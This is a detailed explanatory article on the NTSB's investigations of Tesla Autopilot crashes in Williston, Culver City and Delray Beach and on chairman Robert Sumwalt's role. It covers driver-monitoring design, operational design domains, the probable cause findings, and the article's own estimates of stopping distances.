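# Robert Sumwalt and the NTSB Findings on the Culver City and Delray Beach Tesla Autopilot Crashes

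## What is the NTSB, how does Autopilot work, and what was Sumwalt's part?

On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S ran into the back of a fire truck parked across a freeway lane in Culver City, California. No one reported an injury. On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Both cars were running on Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes. Its reports, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) on Culver City and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* on Delray Beach, found that each driver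 had relied too much on the automation and that Autopilot's design had let him stop supervising it. The Delray Beach report also found that Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that the federal regulator had not developed a way to check whether carmakers set such limits.

Robert Sumwalt chaired the NTSB when both crashes happened and when it reported on them. Some of the sharpest criticisms of Tesla's safeguards are his own rather than the Board's, and he made them about an earlier crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016.

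### An investigator and a regulator

Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. The agency determines why they happened and recommends ways to prevent more, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee in his written testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, that the NTSB "is not a regulatory agency". It does not set operating standards or certify people, companies or equipment.

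The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. It sets safety standards, investigates defects and can seek recalls, while the states register cars and oversee drivers. A new technology usually reaches the road before any standard for it exists. Manufacturers design and test it and decide when to sell it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's report on Williston, gives the example of electronic stability control, which reduces skidding. It began to appear on new cars in the 1990s, and NHTSA's requirement that all new light vehicles have it took effect in September 2011. Autopilot also went on sale before there was a standard for it. The NTSB's current summary of this work, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still lists no performance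 standards for partial automation or for systems that monitor the driver.

Each NTSB investigation ends with a probable cause, a formal statement of why the accident happened. The statement can include several causes and contributing factors. The one for Delray Beach includes the actions of a truck driver, a car driver, a carmaker and a regulator. A probable cause does not assign legal fault. Under federal regulations, the agency's investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and the agency does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

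Federal law keeps the reports out of damages suits for the same reason. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code, published on the government's govinfo site, forbids anyone to put any part of a Board report into evidence, or otherwise use it, in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Investigators write to prevent the next accident, not to satisfy the rules of evidence, and no opposing side tests their conclusions as it would at trial. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a federal district court in Washington State threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, although the other side argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible. The rule applies to both sides of a lawsuit, so neither a bereaved family nor Tesla can use the Board's report to show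 a jury what it found about Autopilot's design or the driver.

### Level 2, and where Tesla meant drivers to use it

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Autopilot is a Level 2 (partial automation) system. It steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road, understand what the system cannot do, and be ready to take over at any moment.

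Autopilot has two main components. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) holds the speed the driver sets. When the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead in the lane, TACC slows the car to keep a set following distance, then accelerates back to the chosen speed when the lane clears. Autosteer keeps the car inside its lane. It needs visible lane markings, and a driver can switch it on only when TACC is already running. The NTSB mostly uses "Autopilot" to mean the two working together. The cars also had automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate safety system that brakes when it calculates that a frontal collision is imminent.

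A system like this has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as type of road, speed, weather and light. Tesla published Autopilot's, and Sumwalt summarized it for the Senate. He said Tesla designed Autopilot for highways with a center divider, no cross traffic and clear lane markings, and not for city streets, constantly changing traffic, winding roads with sharp curves, or weather with poor visibility. Tesla's 2016 owner's manual described Autosteer as intended only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Traffic joins and leaves a limited-access road by ramps, so nothing should cross it.

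The NTSB distinguished between hard constraints on Autopilot's use, which the software enforces, and soft constraints, which Tesla only states on the screen or in the manual. The hard constraints included a cap on cruising speed and a requirement that the seat belt be latched before Autopilot would start. The restriction on road type was a soft constraint. Autopilot used GPS and commercial map data to identify the type of road, which affected how fast it would go, but drivers could still turn it on wherever it could detect the lane markings. The car therefore already had most of the technology needed to enforce the road restriction.

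The remaining hard constraint was a check on the driver. Autopilot measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, and uses it as a sign that the driver is engaged. The weight of the driver's hands is enough. If the system detects no torque for long enough, which could be minutes, the instrument panel shows a message to hold the wheel. A chime follows, then a louder chime and a final message. If the driver still does nothing, the car slows to a stop in its lane. In the version on the Williston car, the driver could restart this sequence repeatedly by touching the wheel.

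The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement. Driving is a visual task, and a person can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at something else. The agency also drew on decades of research showing that people are bad at passively supervising automation, which is what a Level 2 system requires them to do. Other ways to check engagement existed by 2017, such as the small infrared camera on the steering column of Cadillac's 2018 CT6, which tracked the position of the driver's head.

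### Williston, 2016

The NTSB worked most of this out while investigating the crash that killed Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio. On May 7, 2016, Brown was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across the road. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof.

Data from the car showed how little he had been touching the wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected torque on seven occasions, for 25 seconds altogether. Sumwalt later gave the share as 2 percent in his Senate testimony, though 25 seconds in 37 minutes is closer to 1 percent. The longest stretch without detected hands lasted nearly 6 minutes. Seven times the panel told Brown to hold the wheel, and six times a chime followed, but he never let the warnings run as far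 as the second chime. In other words, half a minute of contact was enough to keep Autopilot available for the whole trip. (Investigators had to rely on Tesla's proprietary software to retrieve and interpret these records, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.)

Brown's last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. The investigators calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other, but Brown did not brake or steer. The car's sensors did not identify the truck, so neither the collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated.

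The road was also unsuitable for Autopilot. US Highway 27A has four lanes and a median at that point, but it also has intersections and private driveways. Tesla's software nonetheless classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, Brown had been able to use Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016, which is how the NTSB learned of the crash, and closed it in January 2017. The investigation covered an estimated 43,781 cars, and NHTSA identified no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot (NHTSA, 2017). On a test track, neither the Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed AEB through model year 2016 to brake for such vehicles, so by that standard the Tesla had worked as designed.

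The NTSB accepted this but still faulted the design. In September 2017, it determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. NHTSA had examined whether the product had malfunctioned or fallen short of its design, while the NTSB investigated why the two vehicles had collided and what might have prevented the crash.

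The overreliance finding is an inference, though a reasonable one, based on Brown's long hands-off periods and his choice of roads. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive, and their examination of his phone and one of his laptops was inconclusive because of damage. They also left open whether he did not know Tesla's guidance or did not follow it. His family disputed the idea that the car had killed him. Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) quotes their statement, which described a "small window of time" in which neither Brown nor the Tesla noticed the truck.

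### Sumwalt and the recommendations

Sumwalt joined the Board in August 2006 and was its chairman from August 10, 2017, until the end of June 2021, according to AIN's *Robert Sumwalt To Leave NTSB at End of June* (2021). He had been chairman for about a month when the Board met on September 12, 2017, to consider the Williston crash. Before joining the Board, he was a pilot for 32 years, 24 of them with Piedmont Airlines and US Airways, and, as Vertical reported, he chaired the pilots' union's group on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

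Sumwalt opened the meeting by saying that the car's automation had not detected the truck and had not been designed or required to. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported him saying that perfect self-driving cars would save tens of thousands of lives a year, but "Until we get there, somebody still has to drive." He granted that "Tesla's system worked as designed", BloombergNEF reported, but objected to the design, which suited limited tasks in a limited range of environments. "System safeguards were lacking," he said in Fortune's account. Tesla had allowed Brown to use Autopilot "outside of the environment for which it was designed", and the system gave him "far too much leeway" to divert his attention. Tesla replied that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and that it would evaluate the Board's recommendations.

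Three of those recommendations run through everything that followed:

- In H-17-41 the Board asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to add "system safeguards" that would keep drivers from using the automation outside the conditions the companies had designed it for.
- In H-17-42 it asked the same six to develop ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" while the automation is in use, and to alert a driver whose engagement is lacking.
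- In H-17-38 it asked NHTSA to "develop a method to verify" that makers of Level 2 cars had put in the safeguards described in H-17-41.

NHTSA told the Board it had no plans to develop such a method, and the NTSB later listed that failure as one of the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

Two days after the meeting, Sumwalt joined a concurring statement by fellow member Christopher Hart that went beyond the Board's formal findings. The Board had concluded that where a system does not restrict itself to suitable conditions, "the risk of driver misuse remains". Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or experiment with the car's limits. He added that the name "Autopilot" could persuade the public that they need not pay attention, whereas airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when theirs is on. He argued that carmakers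 must therefore design the limits into the system "rather than leaving that decision up to the driver". The two later crashes bear directly on this argument.

The Williston report lists Sumwalt, Hart, Earl Weener and Bella Dinh-Zarr as the four members who adopted it. The NTSB's Culver City brief has a date, August 22, 2019, but no members' names, and the agency's Delray Beach page names no members either. The findings in those two cases are therefore the agency's, and neither document shows how Sumwalt or any other member voted. Sumwalt's September 2017 remarks and his decision to join Hart's statement are his own. His Senate testimony of November 20, 2019, is harder to attribute to either him or the agency, because he gave it as chairman and wrote much of it as "we". In it, while the Delray Beach investigation was still open, he told senators that the highway where the crash happened was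 outside Autopilot's operational design domain.

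## Why did a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City?

The Culver City crash happened four months after the Board met about the Williston crash, on the kind of road Tesla had intended for Autopilot. Interstate 405 is a freeway with a concrete median barrier and no cross traffic. On the morning of January 22, 2018, a car and a motorcycle collided on the northbound side. A California Highway Patrol car pulled onto the left shoulder of the southbound side, and a fire truck stopped diagonally across the southbound carpool lane, both with their emergency lights flashing. About 25 minutes after that collision, a 47-year-old man was driving to work in the carpool lane in a 2014 Model S with Autopilot on. His car hit the back of the unoccupied fire truck at 31 mph.

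### The last 15 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the car's approach from data that Tesla downloaded and gave to investigators. Fifteen seconds before impact, the car was doing 9 mph in heavy traffic and speeding up behind another vehicle. By 7 seconds before impact, it was holding 21 mph behind a different vehicle, which the driver remembered as a large SUV or pickup. That vehicle was slowing, and the gap closed from 148 feet to 108. Three to 4 seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead moved right to get around the fire truck.

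TACC no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated the car from 21 to 31 mph, toward the set speed. The driver had set that speed to 80 mph about five minutes earlier, although the limit was 65 and he told investigators he had chosen 65. The system did not detect a stationary object and set off the forward collision warning until 0.49 second before impact, when the car was a little over 20 feet from the truck. AEB did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

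The Tesla had room to stop, but neither the car nor its driver recognized the fire truck in time to brake. Three seconds before impact, the truck was 112 feet ahead, according to InsideEVs' *The Four Sides Of A Tesla Autopilot Crash Are Revealed By NTSB*, which draws on the investigation's files. TACC can brake at up to 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity), according to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019). From 21 mph, that would stop the car in about 30 feet. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked at 0.7 g would have needed about 85 feet, even with TACC accelerating in the meantime. These stopping distances, which are not the NTSB's, assume a dry, level road and ignore the short delay before brakes reach full force.

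### Why the sensors missed the truck

A stopped truck approaches a moving car's radar at the same speed as a road sign, a barrier or a bridge. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduces a blog post from that year in which Tesla described the difficulty. When a road rises toward an overhead sign or dips under a bridge, the radar return often looks like a collision course, and GPS is not accurate enough to determine whether the car will pass underneath. A car that braked for every such return would repeatedly brake for no reason, with traffic behind it. Tesla's solution was to have its cars record where these objects were and learn from the drivers who passed them safely. That helps with fixed objects such as bridges, but not with a fire truck that stopped a few minutes ago.

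A camera can help by confirming that the object is a vehicle. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla wrote that radar could now serve as a primary sensor without that confirmation. But Tesla told the NTSB that AEB on the crash car needed radar and camera to agree before it would brake, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire truck standing at an angle is probably such a shape. Requiring agreement reduces false braking but causes the system to miss some real obstacles. Tesla also said that half a second was probably too little time for AEB to act.

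Investigators had no data from the camera, so they could not determine which sensor was late. The driver told them that Autopilot worked badly when he drove toward the sun, and that Tesla had earlier replaced the car's camera and radar. The NTSB did not connect either point to the crash.

The vehicle ahead made the problem harder by hiding the truck until the last few seconds. Engineers call this a cut-out, in which a lead vehicle abruptly leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, tested this scenario on a track with a newer Model S than the one that crashed. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018) reports that the car stopped for a stationary vehicle in plain view at every speed tested, but responded very late or not at all in the cut-out. The testers worried that its success with vehicles in plain view would encourage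 drivers to rely on the system in cut-outs too. The problem was not limited to Tesla. Euro NCAP's *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) concluded that, across the ten models in that series, only an alert driver could avoid a collision in the harder scenarios.

Tesla had warned in the owner's manual that TACC might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the car ahead moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph. The Culver City car was traveling at less than half that speed when its lead vehicle moved. Newer cars do much better on the track. The data sheet in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving 2025* (2025) gives the current Model S full marks for adaptive cruise control, and the tests included a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle.

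### What the driver was doing

The driver had bought the car used about six months earlier, partly for Autopilot. A salesman at a Tesla dealership showed him how it worked, and he never read the manual. Hart had said the same of most owners. But the driver did not think the car drove itself, and he told the NTSB that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate for that reason, though he called the system reliable. He liked using it in carpool lanes because the cars ahead seldom changed lanes there.

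Autopilot was on for 29 minutes 4 seconds of the 66-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time, or about 4 percent. The final stretch on Autopilot lasted 13 minutes 48 seconds, and the system detected his hands for 51 seconds of it. During that stretch, the panel displayed four alerts to put his hands on the wheel. He left the first unanswered for 15 seconds, which triggered a chime, and cleared the other three sooner. The system detected no torque on the wheel in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds.

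The driver said he was looking forward, with his hand on his knee and touching the bottom of the wheel. He said he saw the large vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had coffee and a bagel with him but was unsure whether he was holding either. He told a Highway Patrol officer that the radio had distracted him, then told the NTSB, "Maybe I was changing the radio, maybe not." He also believed he had been traveling at close to 65 mph, but the car had been going between 4 and 24 mph.

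A passenger in a car alongside wrote that the driver "appeared to be looking down at a cell phone or other device" in his left hand and "wasn't watching the road ahead at all", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Driver Seen Gazing Down Before 2018 Crash on Autopilot* (2019). The driver denied using his phone. Phone records rule out a call or text in the minutes before the crash, but they do not show whether he was holding the phone or using an app. The passenger's statement calls for some caution because it reached investigators through Tesla's corporate office, and Tesla had an interest in its contents. But it should not be dismissed, since the passenger had a close view and no evident stake. The NTSB did not resolve the conflict. Its analysis lists the bagel, the coffee and the radio as possible distractions, but not the phone.

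### Why no alert came

Tesla gave the NTSB the timings for the software on the crash car. They apply on a divided road without sharp cornering, a construction zone, a system fault or a foot on the accelerator. The first visual alert appears after the following time without detected torque:

- 3 minutes above 45 mph, with a vehicle ahead
- 2 minutes above 45 mph, with no vehicle ahead
- 10 minutes between 8 and 25 mph

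If the driver still applies no torque, chimes sound 15, 25 and 30 seconds after the visual alert, and the car begins slowing to a stop at the third chime. Any detected torque cancels the warnings, and the count restarts from zero when the torque stops.

Tesla told drivers in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel "at all times". The 10-minute limit depended on the car's current speed, even though this car was set to reach 80 mph as soon as the lane cleared. That weakens the case for allowing more time between alerts in slow traffic, where crashes are milder and frequent alerts irritate people.

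Autopilot had not detected torque on the steering wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds when the car hit the truck. Under the 10-minute limit, the driver's next alert was more than six minutes away. By the time the NTSB reported in August 2019, Tesla had cut the limit for speeds below 25 mph to 2 minutes. The table compares when each step would have occurred.

| Step | 10-minute limit (crash car) | 2-minute limit (later software) |
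|---|---|---|
| Visual alert | 6 min 19 s after impact | 1 min 41 s before impact |
| First chime | 6 min 34 s after | 1 min 26 s before |
| Second chime | 6 min 44 s after | 1 min 16 s before |
| Third chime, car starts to slow | 6 min 49 s after | 1 min 11 s before |

The NTSB published the limits and the 3 minutes 41 seconds, but not these times, which come from subtraction. They assume that the low-speed limit applied throughout, that the driver ignored every warning, and that Tesla kept the same intervals between the later steps. The first assumption is the weakest, because the NTSB says only that the car's speed fell below 25 mph during this period and gives no limit for speeds between 25 and 45 mph or below 8. Still, the absence of an alert is consistent with a slow drive, because an alert would have appeared 41 seconds before impact if the car had been following another vehicle at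 a steady speed above 45 mph.

Under the shorter limit, if the driver had ignored every alert, the car would have been slowing down more than a minute before it reached the fire truck. But he had answered all four earlier alerts. If he had answered this one immediately with a brief touch of the wheel, the count would have restarted, and the next alert would have been due about 19 seconds after the crash. The shorter limit would have made him touch the wheel at some point in those last minutes, but probably not when the lead vehicle moved away.

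*Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* (Levin and Beene, 2019) reports that Tesla said it had adjusted the intervals between warnings. Some drivers saw a much larger change than the NTSB's 2-minute figure suggests. *Tesla's latest Autopilot update comes with more 'nag'* (Electrek, 2018) put the interval at 15 to 20 seconds after a June 2018 update, but didn't specify a speed. At that rate, the Culver City driver would have had about a dozen alerts in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds.

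### How much missing torque proves

The NTSB took the lack of detected steering-wheel torque in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds as a sign that the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot. But the driver said he was touching the bottom of the wheel, and the witness, a passenger, reported seeing his right hand there, though their accounts agree on little else. If they were right, the sensor failed to detect his hand.

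That is quite possible, because the sensor measures turning force, not contact, and touching the wheel was not enough to clear the alert. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in June 2018 that the company would reword the alert to make clear that drivers needed to apply "slight up or downward force on the wheel" (Reisinger, 2018, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Is Changing Its ‘Hold Steering Wheel’ Alerts*).

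In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They filmed 14 people new to partial automation driving a 2020 Model 3 for a month, and recorded 3,858 alerts. Among the alerts that stopped at the first level and for which the video showed the driver's hands, 52 percent began with at least one hand already on the wheel. For alerts overall, the share fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth, as drivers grew used to letting go. The Culver City driver had six months' practice, so the later figure may fit him better, though his car had different software and much longer intervals. A hand on the wheel is also less likely to go undetected for nearly four minutes than for a few seconds.

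Torque on the steering wheel is also poor evidence that a driver is watching the road. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT in which some drivers nudged the wheel with a knee. Over a month, the drivers triggered 26 percent more first-level alerts per 1,000 miles but 64 percent fewer escalated ones, because they had learned how long they could ignore the system. They also spent more of the time around each alert looking away from the road. IIHS president David Harkey says there that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

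After Williston, the Board found that steering wheel torque was a weak safeguard, and the same weakness makes it poor evidence against a driver. There is better evidence for the finding of inattention. The driver did not see a fire truck with its lights flashing, although the vehicle ahead of him and the witness's car both moved over to avoid it, and he did nothing in the 3 to 4 seconds after it came into view. Overreliance is less certain because it is an inference about what he was thinking, though a reasonable one given that he called the system reliable and kept letting go of the wheel after each alert.

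A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention, but it can still miss distraction. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles moments after a car ahead had swerved around them, killing three people. Ford's system tracked where drivers were looking, but the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that a brief glance at the road could reset its distraction timer, and that the system could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

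### The probable cause

According to InsideEVs, the California Highway Patrol blamed only the driver, for traveling at an unsafe speed for the traffic conditions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) was controlling the car's speed and accelerating toward the 80 mph he had set.

The NTSB gave a probable cause in three parts: the driver did not respond to the fire truck because of "inattention and overreliance" on the car's driver assistance, Autopilot's design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task", and the driver used the system "in ways inconsistent with guidance and warnings from the manufacturer". In the Williston crash, the Board had listed the design only as a contributing factor.

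The design finding is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on what the driver's hands and eyes were doing. Tesla's own timings show that Autopilot would let a driver in slow freeway traffic go 10 minutes without detected torque on the steering wheel before giving a warning. The NTSB's brief makes no new recommendation. It quotes H-17-42, which asked manufacturers after the Williston crash for a better way to sense driver engagement, and notes that Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not replied.

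Tesla considered divided highways such as I-405 suitable for Autopilot, so a software lock restricting it to suitable roads would still have let the driver use it that morning. In its finding, the NTSB did not fault him for using it there.

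## Why did a Tesla on Autopilot drive under a crossing truck in Delray Beach?

The Delray Beach crash happened on a kind of road where Tesla had told drivers not to use Autosteer. Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving to work in a 2018 Model 3 at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, before sunrise. He was heading south on US Highway 441 as a tractor-trailer was leaving a farm by a private driveway on his right. The truck driver meant to cross the southbound lanes and turn north. He slowed at the stop sign but did not fully stop, the NTSB found, and pulled across the highway at about 11 mph.

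Banner's car was going 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. It hit the side of the trailer just behind the midpoint and went underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed him. The car coasted another 1,680 feet before it stopped in the median. The truck driver was unhurt.

The truck driver told investigators that he had seen the traffic but thought he had "plenty of time", because in the dark the cars looked farther away than they were. He also said he should have been more careful at the stop sign. *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash*, a 2023 reconstruction by The Washington Post, draws on his interview and other records. Banner was driving a quarter faster than the speed limit, though nobody can say whether that affected the truck driver's judgment.

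### Twelve seconds

Banner turned on TACC 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds after that, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). The car detected no torque on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds, so he had let go, or at least stopped applying force, about 2 seconds after turning on Autosteer. Neither he nor the car braked or swerved.

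Tesla told the NTSB why the car neither warned Banner nor braked for the truck. Autopilot did not prompt Banner to hold the wheel because roughly 8 seconds without torque on it was "too short to trigger a warning under the circumstances". Tesla had not designed the forward collision warning or AEB to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. Autopilot's cameras also did not consistently recognize the truck as an obstacle.

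In 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Musk told reporters that an improved radar would likely have detected the trailer, according to *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019). Banner's newer car still did not brake. Better radar would not have been enough on its own, because AEB was not meant to respond to a crossing vehicle even when the sensors detected one.

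After Banner's death, Tesla's camera system still had trouble with trailers seen from the side. A former Autopilot employee, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that a truck could appear to float 20 feet above the road in one camera view, like an overpass, and to sit 25 feet below ground in another. The employee did not claim to know how the truck had appeared in the camera views from Banner's car. In 2021, Tesla still had staff labeling images of sideways trucks to train the software.

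### A divided highway with driveways

Before using Autosteer for the first time, a driver had to accept a message saying it was meant for roads with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, the same conditions Sumwalt had listed for the Senate. Kuntz (2025) quoted the message in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, an appeal court's opinion in the family's lawsuit.

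US 441 meets part of that description. It has two southbound lanes and an earthen median, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, and Autosteer detected the lane markings well enough to switch on. But Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) noted that the five miles around the crash site have about 34 intersections and private driveways. That averages one every 780 feet or so, a distance a car covers in under 8 seconds at 69 mph.

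TACC responds to vehicles ahead in the same lane, but a crossing truck arrives from the side and fills the lane for a few seconds. An engineer can reasonably leave that case out for a limited-access highway. On US 441, the driver had to watch for crossing vehicles at every driveway without the system's help.

The NTSB called the stretch of road "clearly outside" the environment Tesla had designed Autopilot for, but Banner could still turn it on there. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that when a system turns on, some users will conclude that "it must be intended to work there". An owner who had clicked through the message months earlier would have had little else to tell them where Autopilot was meant to be used.

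### The probable cause

In its March 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention "due to overreliance on automation", which it said explained why he did not react to the truck. It said Autopilot's design, which "permitted disengagement by the driver", had contributed, as had Tesla's failure to limit the system to "the conditions for which it was designed". It also cited NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying that makers of Level 2 cars had built in such limits. NHTSA responded that it would review the report and that every vehicle on sale requires a human driver to stay in control.

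In his own statement, Sumwalt called Delray Beach "the third fatal vehicle crash we have investigated" in which overreliance on Autopilot, together with its operational design, had "led to tragic consequences". The other two were Williston and a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where a Model X hit a concrete barrier and killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. Sumwalt didn't count Culver City because nobody died there.

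He went further in February 2021. In the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a letter he signed as chairman, he told the regulator that the crash occurred "because of Tesla's lack of appropriate safeguards and NHTSA's inaction". That sentence leaves out the truck driver, whom the Board had listed first, and the Board had called the other two contributing factors. Because the letter was an argument for regulation, the Board's probable cause statement is the better guide to what the agency found.

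The probable causes for the two crashes differ in more than their facts:

| Element | Culver City (August 2019) | Delray Beach (March 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user's error | Absent | Part of the cause |
| Driver's inattention and overreliance | Part of the cause | Part of the cause |
| Autopilot's design let the driver disengage | Part of the cause | Contributing factor |
| Driver's use of the system against Tesla's warnings | Part of the cause | Absent |
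| Tesla's failure to limit use to suitable conditions | Absent | Contributing factor |
| NHTSA's failure to verify such limits | Absent | Contributing factor |

The NTSB did not explain the change in the third row, but it may reflect the truck driver's failure to yield in Delray Beach, as in Williston, rather than a softer judgment on Tesla's design. In Culver City, the fire truck was parked with its lights flashing and nobody else on the freeway had done anything to cause the collision, which left only the driver and his car as possible causes.

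Banner went against Tesla's instructions by using Autosteer on US 441, much as the Culver City driver did by letting go of the wheel. The NTSB counted the misuse against the driver in Culver City but left Banner's out of the probable cause in Delray Beach. Instead, it named those who could have prevented Banner's misuse, faulting Tesla for not restricting the system and NHTSA for not checking that Tesla had.

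In the Williston case, the NTSB had said that the design permitted the driver's "prolonged disengagement". For Delray Beach, it also shortened this to "disengagement", presumably because 7.7 seconds is hard to call prolonged.

### What ten seconds of use can show

As soon as the preliminary findings came out, Tesla said in a statement that Banner had engaged Autopilot just 10 seconds before the crash, "immediately removed his hands from the wheel", and had not used the system at any other time in that drive (quoted in Cook, 2019, *Tesla's Autopilot was engaged before fatal Florida crash*).

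The NTSB had much weaker evidence of overreliance in the Delray Beach crash than in its earlier cases. The Williston driver almost never touched the wheel during 37 minutes on Autopilot. The Culver City driver repeatedly cleared alerts and then let go of the wheel again. Banner showed no such pattern on the morning he died. In its discussion, the NTSB took the 7.7 seconds without steering-wheel torque as a sign of disengagement "likely due to overreliance on the Autopilot system", but it left out the word "likely" when it stated the probable cause.

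Those seconds have other possible explanations. The wheel sensor can miss a resting hand, as the research on Model 3 drivers showed. Banner may also have turned on Autopilot because he already wanted to do something else, such as reach for an object. That would still be reliance, and arguably a clearer case of it, since he would have been trusting the car to handle a dark road with cross traffic while he was busy. The Washington Post concluded that nobody can know what he was doing.

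Banner's background also leaves it unclear whether he understood Autopilot's limits. His wife, Kim, told investigators that he had researched Teslas for years. Around the time he bought the car, Tesla's website had a video of a Tesla negotiating intersections with the words "The car is driving itself", although the video was about the more advanced Full Self-Driving package. In court, Tesla described Banner as a software engineer and car enthusiast who had declined to buy that package and had received repeated warnings. If Tesla was right, he probably understood the limits, and his mistake looks more like a calculated risk than a misunderstanding.

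Inattention is on firmer ground. A truck crossed in front of him, in view of the car's own forward camera, and he did nothing.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. Tesla told the court it was "undisputed" that Banner could have avoided the crash. The distances suggest that any margin would have been small.

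At 69 mph, a car covers 101 feet per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g on a dry, level road, as in the Culver City estimate, the car travels 152 feet before braking and 227 feet while braking, or 379 feet in all. To stop short of the trailer, the driver has to notice the danger at least 3.7 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it.

If the trailer was a common 53-foot model, about 50 feet of the truck had already crossed Banner's path when he hit it. At 11 mph, the truck would have taken about 3 seconds to travel that far, which is roughly how long Banner had to notice it in his path.

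| Time before impact | Distance to impact at 69 mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 s | 1,245 ft | Banner turns on TACC |
| 9.9 s | 1,002 ft | He turns on Autosteer |
| 7.7 s | 779 ft | Period without detected torque begins |
| 3.7 s | 379 ft | Last chance to notice the truck and still stop |
| Just over 3 s | A little over 300 ft | Front of the truck enters his lane |
| 1.6 s | 162 ft | Latest braking point, according to The Washington Post |

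The distances, the 3.7 seconds and the truck's position are estimates from the published figures, not NTSB findings. They are based on constant speeds for both vehicles. The Washington Post's figure of 1.6 seconds comes from test stops by the magazine Car and Driver. It implies braking at close to 1 g and includes no reaction time.

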